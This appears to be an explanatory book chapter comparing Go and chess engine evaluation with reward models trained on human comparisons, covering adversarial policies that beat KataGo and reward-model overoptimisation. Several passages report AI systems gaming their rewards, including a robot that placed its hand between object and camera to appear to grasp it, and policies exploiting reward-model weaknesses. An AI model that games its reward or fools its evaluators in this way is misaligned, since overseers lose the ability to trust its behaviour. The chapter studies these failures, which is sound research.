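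Against GNU Go, simulation balancing won 62.6 per cent of games and imitation 59.3 per cent, a difference that could be chance. On the full board, simulation balancing with its 9×9 weights scored 33 per cent and imitation 42 per cent. Multiplying one feature's rating to allow for the larger board raised simulation balancing's score to 41 per cent. Huang and colleagues didn't train it on full-board positions, so the test shows that the 9×9 weights transferred badly, but not how well the method would work if trained on the full board.

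The evaluation error on the training positions kept falling as training continued, but the win rate levelled off and perhaps declined slightly. The balancing objective was closer than move agreement to measuring what helped the search, but this did not justify minimising it indefinitely.

The weights were very different. Balancing favoured some ugly shapes that strong players almost never choose, possibly because these moves let the playouts settle correctly whether a group would live. It also made playouts much more certain to play simple captures and rescues. Strong players sometimes have a subtle alternative to rescuing their stones, such as a threat elsewhere, but a playout can't follow it up. An expert's move may therefore be best for an expert but lead to the wrong result when a playout has to finish the game.

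### AlphaGo's move and value networks

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It combined playouts with neural networks for predicting moves and judging positions. Silver and Hassabis (2016) report in *AlphaGo* that the program's first move-prediction network learned from 30 million moves in human games and predicted 57 per cent of human moves, up from the previous record of 44 per cent.

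The developers then improved a copy of this network through self-play, making its moves more likely after wins and less likely after losses. The textbook *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the improved copy won about 80 per cent of its games against the original. The improved copy, which used no search, also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, one of the best open-source Go programs.

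AlphaGo's search still used the original network to suggest moves, because the stronger copy gave worse results in that role. The developers suspected that people consider a variety of promising moves, while training a network to win makes it concentrate on a single best move. Silver and Tesauro had similarly found that stronger play could give worse results in their playouts.

The search used the predictions mainly to decide which moves to try first. It picked the move with the highest total of average value so far plus a bonus. In the textbook's simplified version, the bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's predicted probability and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. If P is 0.5, this is 0.25 after one try and 0.005 after 99. The search therefore tries a human-looking move early, but the move has to keep producing good values to be chosen.

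Those values came partly from a separate value network. The developers first trained it on positions from human games, labelled with the results, and it memorised the games. Their 2016 paper in *Nature* gives a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) attributes the memorisation to the strong correlation between successive positions, which differ by only one stone and have the same label. A large network can therefore learn to recognise a particular game and output its result.

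To reduce memorisation, AlphaGo's developers generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. About 150,000 games of 200 moves would have supplied as many positions with far less computation, but only 150,000 independent results. With the new data, the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so nearly all the memorisation had disappeared. Texel's tuning had not needed this precaution, because its few hundred weights were too few to memorise individual games.

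In these games the improved move network played both sides, and *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* describes the value network as an ordinary regression on the results. The value network therefore estimates the expected result when that move network plays itself. Like a playout value, the estimate depends on how well the games were played, but the improved move network was a much stronger player than any fast move chooser.

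AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. Its rating was roughly 2200 with only the value network, roughly 2400 with only playouts, and close to 3000 with both. This suggests that the two methods made different errors and that averaging removed some of them.

### AlphaGo Zero predicts experts less well and plays better

AlphaGo Zero, the successor, used no human games. A single network produced both move probabilities and a position value, and it learned from games that the program played against itself with search. The training loss was

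(z − v)² − sum of π × log(p) + a small penalty on large weights.

Here z is the game's result and v is the predicted value. For each move, p is the probability the network assigned and π is the probability the search assigned after looking ahead. The network learned to choose moves from its own search and to predict values from game results. The results kept the values meaningful, as the fixed piece-lead term had done in Samuel's 1959 program.

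*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and found some that human players had not used. It later beat AlphaGo 100 games to none.

For comparison, the developers trained a network of similar design on expert games and gave it the same search. The textbook's account of the experiment has three main results:

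- The network trained on expert games was stronger at first, but the self-play network overtook it after about 20 hours. They levelled off at about 3500 and over 4000 Elo points.
- After about 15 hours, the self-play network was also better at predicting who would win professional games.
- At every stage of training, the self-play network was worse at predicting which moves the experts would play.

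The self-play network predicted the experts' moves less often than the network trained on expert games, but it judged positions better, even in positions from human games. This is unusually direct evidence that better position judgement doesn't require closer agreement with expert moves. A low rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that a program has surpassed the experts, since a bad program also disagrees with them, but the match results rule out weak play as the explanation here.

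Agreement with human moves and playing strength can still rise together in Go. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added search to a network trained on professional games and kept the search close to the network's predictions, a tie to human play that AlphaGo Zero's training lacked. Most settings improved both the prediction of human moves and the win rate against the network without search, and some of these won more than 90 per cent of games. This is probably because professionals also look ahead, so moderate search corrects network mistakes that they would not make.

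### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Training on game results doesn't guarantee good judgement in positions missing from the training games. KataGo, an open-source program that learns from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat it.

The opponent started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not inspect the network's weights. To give it a chance of learning, the researchers began with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to later versions and deeper searches as the opponent improved.

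The first opponent was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used for KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. KataGo had trained under these rules, but the weakness was narrow, and the researchers easily fixed it by barring KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. This change hardly affected KataGo's strength against its normal version.

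They then trained a second opponent against the repaired program, and it found a more serious fault. It let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to save the stones before it was too late. The win rates depended on the number of visits, which is roughly the number of positions KataGo examined per move:

| KataGo's search | Games won by the opponent |
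|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. The opponents that beat it, however, lost to amateurs. They had learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudged, much as a language model in training can find answers that a reward model overrates. KataGo's searches evidently started from bad evaluations of the ring, and searching more positions helped only when the search reached the capture in time.

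Self-play had probably missed the fault because, as with Deep Thought, neither copy of the program could exploit it. Comparing the program's moves with experts' moves would probably not have revealed it either, since experts rarely build such rings.

Other programs shared KataGo's weakness. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues also describe separate work in which Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. The opponent won 90 per cent of games when the program played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

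### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer added positions from the attacks to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes later attacks and defences. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two newer attacks. The researchers then retrained an earlier attacking program against the May 2024 version of KataGo, and it won 56 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attacking program still captured a ring of stones, but the ring was larger and more oblong.

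The training had some effect. The new opponent won less often against the retrained KataGo than the original opponent had against a KataGo without this training, even one using 10 million visits. Because the opponents differed, the comparison doesn't measure precisely how much safer the program had become. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture, but both versions still lost to newly trained opponents.

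A repaired program should be tested against an opponent that can adapt to the repair. Training on examples of one ring of stones helps the network handle similar rings, but an opponent can then search for a variation that the examples don't cover. Developers may eventually cover enough variations to make further attacks impractical, but the defenses tested in 2024 had not reached that point.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on KataGo's 2026 networks. They may well defend better against the known attacks, but the only way to find out whether the fault is gone is to train an opponent against them.

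## Reward models trained on human comparisons, 2017–2023

Reward-model training in its modern form began with experiments on Atari video games and simulated robots. The aim was to teach tasks that people can recognise as done well but can't easily demonstrate or define in code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicted the choice from the difference between the two clips' total rewards. The researchers compared these scores to Elo ratings in chess.

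People kept comparing new clips of the program's behaviour as it learned to raise its predicted reward, and the network was repeatedly refitted to their answers. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The fit assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. This assumption limits the influence of any one surprising answer, as Hoki's flat loss curve did in shogi.

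### Training a language model on comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the method to train language models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. Each step has a counterpart in game programs:

| Reward-model training | Game programs |
|---|---|
| People compare answers to the same prompt | An expert chooses among the legal moves |
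| The reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher | The evaluation function learns to score the expert's move higher |
| A language model, the policy, learns to write high-scoring answers | Search looks for moves that lead to high scores |
| A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point | Some Go programs keep search close to predicted human moves |

In the third step, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The penalty enters through the reward:

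reward = score − c × log(p / p0).

Here p is the probability the policy now gives the summary, p0 is the probability the starting model gave it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 100 times as probable, the logarithm is 4.6, and with c at 0.1 the summary loses 0.46 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty helps keep the outputs varied and similar to those the reward model saw in training.

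People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model to those written by Reddit users in 61 per cent of comparisons. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent.

OpenAI then extended the method to the wide range of requests its customers sent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing each prompt's comparisons as one example prevented the overfitting. AlphaGo's value network had memorised games for a similar reason.

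### Pushing a score too far

Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this. The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the fault. Early clips probably contained little skilled scoring, much as Samuel's master games contained few bad positions.

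Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, with penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation kept raising their predicted quality, but people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with people's preferences.

This resembles Deep Thought's tuning, where the best weights appeared before agreement peaked. But Deep Thought's team kept changing the evaluation function to fit the same games, whereas here the reward model stayed fixed and the policy moved towards answers that the reward model overrated. The opponents trained to beat KataGo are a closer parallel.

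When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries, although this explained only part of their advantage.

How well a score agrees with people also depends on which outputs are compared. ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with people about 57 per cent of the time on outputs of the supervised models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on outputs of policies trained with human feedback. On those same outputs, the reward models still agreed with people 62 per cent of the time. Pair accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a score will judge a policy whose outputs differ from those in the test.

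Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes reward models meant to learn preferences between the chat model's own outputs, rather than between outputs from any model. It also warns that the chat model might inflate its score by exploiting the reward models' weaknesses.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring such a curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's score as the true quality.

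They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, much like a one-ply search over n moves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

The score is zero at the start by definition. A larger α means faster initial improvement, and a larger β means that further optimisation does more damage. The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so with invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

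| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the top-scoring answer out of 60,000 would be hardly better than picking it out of four. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted well further out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods without a separate reward model.

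Random errors in the reward model can explain why quality rises more slowly than the score. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. But such noise never makes quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They link the noise to α and the unfamiliar answers to β. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they did not measure the two effects separately.

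Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still notes. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

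At any given distance from the initial policy, the KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score without improving the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Their formula suggests that fresh comparisons would help more. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the predicted gain in the gold score is β × d × log k. With the same invented α and β and a distance of 4, using four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 2.6 to 4. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and the researchers did not test it.

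The gold model also made the problem easier than it is with people, because its labels always favored the answer it scored higher and so were perfectly consistent. The experiment measured how far a reward model departs from the labels it was trained on, but not how far people's labels depart from what they want.

### Good predictions for the wrong reasons

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, looked at individual faults in three simulated robot tasks, where a known reward function supplied the preferences. They fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons for each task and trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

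| Task | Pair accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The bad behaviour scored higher under the learned rewards than the good behaviour of the robots trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation didn't cause the failures.

In the feeding task, almost all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, speed coincided with slightly higher rewards in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. NeuroChess had similarly misjudged queens in the centre.

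Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's speed, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was also relevant. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward could feed the patient without observing the food, so that information was needed only to learn the goal.

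In the itch task, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully greatly improved the result. Deep Blue's developers had also found that adjusting weights can't make up for an important missing feature. The itch network already had the information needed to compute the added input, so a large network doesn't necessarily learn the right feature even when it can represent it.

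### When shared offsets matter

An offset shared by sibling positions can ruin a chess program's choice of move, because search compares positions with different parents. A language model answering a prompt can't switch to an easier prompt, so it only has to compare answers to the one it was given. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the best policy. With the KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

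p0 × e^(score/c).

Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 0 and 2, and c is 1. The best policy raises the second answer's probability to 0.45. Adding 5 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged because it multiplies both terms by the same number, but doubling the scores to 0 and 4 raises it to 0.86.

Offsets can still make training noisier in practice, because a high score may reflect the prompt more than the answer. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects normalised the scores to reduce their variance.

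The same problem occurs when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose the good and bad answers to one prompt score 3 and 1, while those to another score 0.5 and −1.5. A filter that accepts everything above 0.8 will accept the bad answer to the first prompt and reject the good answer to the second, even though the reward model ranks both pairs correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before using scores in safety filters. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) centres scores before transforming and adding the outputs of several reward models.

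OpenAI's 2022 training ended each episode after one answer. If a policy learns to steer a conversation over several turns, it can influence which prompts it receives next, and reward offsets between prompts could then mislead it, just as offsets mislead a search.

Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but a single shift can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a better way to set the zero point. Raters could mark all the answers to a prompt as bad, and training treated those answers as having lost to an imaginary answer with a score of 0. Another option is to compare answers to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues the theory allows.

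### What unlimited comparisons would determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much comparisons reveal about a reward function with unlimited data. If people compare all possible fragments of behaviour, and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. Even the zero point is fixed, because the fragments differ in length and adding 1 to every step's reward would favour the longer ones. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt are much narrower data. They leave each prompt's offset undetermined, because adding a constant to the rewards of all its answers would not change how those answers compare.

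People who never made mistakes would reveal less, since their choices would show only the order of the options and not how far apart they are. Order is enough for minimax search in chess, but not in backgammon, where a program averages over dice rolls, or in reward-model training, which averages over a policy's answers. For example, an even gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is worth as much as the middle one if they score 0, 1 and 2, but five times as much if they score 0, 1 and 10, even though the order is the same.

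These results describe the best possible case. Real people don't make mistakes exactly as the model assumes, and real data sets are small. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a learned reward function has no guarantees in situations very different from those in the training data, since its scores there depend on how the learning method generalises. Heavy optimisation creates a similar problem because it leads the policy to answers that the comparisons never covered.

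### How far the comparison with games holds

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used Go to argue that reward models are a poor substitute for real goals. In his thought experiment, described in The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM*, AlphaGo's developers ask people which of two board positions they prefer, fit a reward model to about 100,000 such comparisons, and train the program to maximize the model's score. Karpathy called a reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024) because it measures what looks good to people, not whether a problem has been solved. AlphaGo Zero supports his argument, since it judged positions better than a network trained on expert games.

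Karpathy also conceded that it is hard to define winning when the task is to summarise an article. This is the best argument against drawing lessons from games. A move can appeal to every expert and still lose the game, but if careful readers who know the original post consistently prefer one summary, it is hard to see how the other could be better. For such tasks, human preference is much closer to the goal itself. When labellers disagree, as OpenAI's did in about 27 per cent of comparisons, some of them may want different things.

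The argument is weaker when people can't see what matters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes one of the 2017 experiments, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would have rewarded the trick further. Chess programmers could play thousands of games to expose a fault that had impressed the experts, but for most writing tasks the only test is to ask people again. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a proof checker or a set of tests can serve the same purpose as the result of a game.

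Reward models also have an advantage over the old evaluation functions because they start from language models that already represent a great deal about text, so missing features are less of a problem than they were for Deep Thought. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model preferred the correct version 97.2 per cent of the time. But large networks leave more room for errors that the data doesn't correct. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that a policy optimised against one reward model often did not improve when scored by another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models helped, but some faults remained because all the models made similar errors.

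Replacing search with policy training also reduces the risk from evaluation errors in some ways and increases it in others. A chess program has to evaluate absurd positions from the first move, whereas a policy starts from a model that already writes sensible answers, and the penalty keeps it close to that model. However, search can correct a bad evaluation by looking ahead to the moves that refute it. A finished answer has no later moves to examine, so the reward model's score is final. Search also starts afresh at every move, while a policy keeps what it has learned about which answers score well, including those that the reward model overrates.

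The analogy with games is therefore most useful for finding likely faults in reward models, especially those caused by gaps in the training comparisons. It is much less useful for predicting how serious those faults will be, because that depends on how far developers optimise the policy and how well people can judge its answers.

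## What the engine record predicts for reward models, and the evidence of 2024–2026

The history of game programs suggests five predictions about reward models. Experiments published since 2024 make it possible to check most of them:

| Prediction | Finding in games | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy is a weak guide to the model that results | Chess weights with nearly equal pair accuracy differed by over 300 rating points | Partly borne out |
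| The spread of scores matters apart from accuracy | Deep Thought's play became erratic as its scores moved closer together | Borne out |
| Faults lie where no one made comparisons, and stronger optimisation finds them | Opponents trained to beat KataGo led it into positions it misjudged | Partly borne out |
| Comparisons of the model's own outputs, and deliberately bad examples, help more than extra data of the same kind | Removing pieces from annotated chess positions helped when more positions did not | Partly borne out for own outputs, untested for bad examples |
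| Developers turn to checkable outcomes where they exist | Chess programmers moved from expert moves to game results | Borne out |

Researchers who study reward models make the claims about accuracy, spread and optimisation themselves, and also recommend comparing the model's own outputs. The claims about deliberately bad examples and checkable outcomes are inferences from the chess experiments, although Karpathy's argument from Go comes close to the claim about outcomes.

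### Pair accuracy and the trained model

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and ask people to judge the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with nine popular reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its top-ranked answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, and trained a copy of the language model to prefer the first. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes.

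On the website's Elo-like scale, the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1216, and the original model scored 1178. By far the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated copy. Accuracy on RewardBench, then the main test of reward models, correlated negatively with these ratings. But accuracy on earlier votes from Chatbot Arena correlated with them at 0.77, higher than any other measure the researchers tried. The correlation reached 0.80 when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst, as one would expect if training exploits weak spots.

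The sample is only nine reward models, and the votes used to measure accuracy came from the same website as the final ratings. The result still shows that pair accuracy can be informative when the test pairs resemble the eventual use.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each to vary their accuracy. Each model then served as the true standard for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

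*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, covering 113 reward models. Most of the benchmark tests whether a reward model scores one good answer above three bad ones. Reward models that did well on it also tended to pick better answers from 16 candidates in tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The team then used 17 of the reward models in PPO training, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Among reward models suited to that policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60, so beyond a moderate level, more accuracy on the benchmark made little difference.

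Two reward models can also choose the same answers for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two that write out a justification before choosing an answer. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, RRM-32B was right 74.7 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1 per cent, and they were also nearly equal on two other benchmarks. But when the researchers trained the same language model with each, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on outside tests even as its reward rose.

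The justifications suggest why. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model correctly chooses a comforting reply to someone who froze during a presentation, but only because the reply uses bullet points. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B. The share of verdicts that were correct for sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the performance of the trained language models. The reward models in Tien and colleagues' earlier robot experiments had the same weakness, ranking the training examples correctly but relying on misleading features.

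This evidence comes from a few reward models that all scored between about 73 and 76 per cent accuracy on HelpSteer3, a range too narrow to show much about what accuracy predicts. Lai and colleagues also relied on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference reasons and judge whether the justifications matched them.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, avoided the narrow range by choosing 13 reward models with widely varying benchmark scores. They used each to train four small language models, and another reward model stood in for human judgement. Accuracy was still a poor guide to the results, even after they adjusted it to ignore errors that their theory identified as harmless.

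Specialised benchmarks give mixed results. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) on the preferences of individual users. The correlations between accuracy and later results were:

| Study | Use of the reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| *PRMB* | Best-of-n | 0.70 |
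| *Personalized RewardBench* | Best-of-n | 0.26 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.61 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |

The studies use two kinds of correlation coefficient and different measures of success, so small differences between their results mean little. *PRMB*, for instance, measured success by similarity to a counsellor's actual reply, which a good answer need not resemble.

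Accuracy generally predicts results in best-of-n better than in reinforcement learning, probably because best-of-n selects from answers that an unchanged language model wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so the reward model has to score answers less and less like those in the accuracy test. For example, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports that three reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but two of them soon led to worse answers under PPO.

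Very low accuracy is still harmful. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, tested language models that had not been trained as judges. They agreed with people in 43 to 52 per cent of comparisons, and training a policy on scores from such judges made it worse. Training the judges raised their accuracy by 29 to 34 percentage points. Pair accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out bad reward models and for choosing one for best-of-n, but it only weakly predicts which of several decent ones will work best in reinforcement learning.

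### The spread of scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why an accurate reward model can still be a poor one to train with. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. If all the policy's usual answers score nearly the same, training hardly changes the policy, even when the reward model ranks those answers perfectly.

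Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and their true qualities are 0, 0.9 and 1. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which reverses the best two. The bad answer is 0.01 below average under A and 0.63 below average under B, so training with B initially pushes it down about 63 times as hard. Training with B will eventually make the second-best answer the most likely, but the 0.1 loss in quality is small compared with the gain from getting rid of the bad answer quickly.

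Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the scores over the answers a policy actually writes. They prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

1 / (average variance)^(1/3).

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its former value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the example. But a reward model whose scores have a wide range overall can still give nearly equal scores to the answers that a particular policy tends to write. The best reward model can therefore differ between policies, which a single ranking of reward models can't show.

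To test the theory, the researchers trained five reward models on the same prompts. They varied how many of the prompts came with answers by the policy itself, and used other models' answers for the rest. A strong existing reward model supplied the true quality of every answer. They also made a version of this true reward that kept its ranking but squeezed the scores together. After putting everything on the same scale, they measured:

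| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

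They then trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on each reward model. The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second figure is negative partly because the experiment included a perfect ranking with deliberately squeezed scores, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is usually harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

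One of the imperfect reward models worked better at first than the true reward, which had a lower variance. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In a test of four publicly available reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true quality.

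In Deep Thought, a narrow range of scores let small errors change the order of the moves. In reinforcement learning, a narrow range of rewards slows training even when the reward model ranks the outputs perfectly.

Developers often hide this slowness by rescaling, which brings back the problem Deep Thought had. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares several answers to the same prompt. Its usual form subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299, the rescaled values are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 give the same values. If the differences of 0.001 are noise, they therefore affect the policy as much as real differences of 1 would.

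*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Without the division by the standard deviation, the trained model wrote better and more varied answers. The division made little difference when the rewards were free of noise. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) also traces reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its output, to tiny score differences that this division magnifies. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) identifies the same cause with two widely used image reward models, which give nearly equal scores to different images from the same prompt.

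Developers can also look for prompts or criteria that produce more varied rewards, instead of magnifying small differences. *MMR1* (2025) proves that prompts whose answers receive more varied rewards guarantee more expected progress per update, and selects training prompts on that basis. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses judges that score answers on several written criteria. Merging all the criteria into one score gave a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for completeness alone, so the method trains on one group of criteria at a time.

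But more spread isn't always better. RewardBench 2 includes prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", and marks a reward model down if its scores for the correct answers differ by more than the gap between correct and incorrect ones. The evidence supports the prediction, as long as the spread comes from real differences in quality.

### Missing comparisons and stronger optimisation

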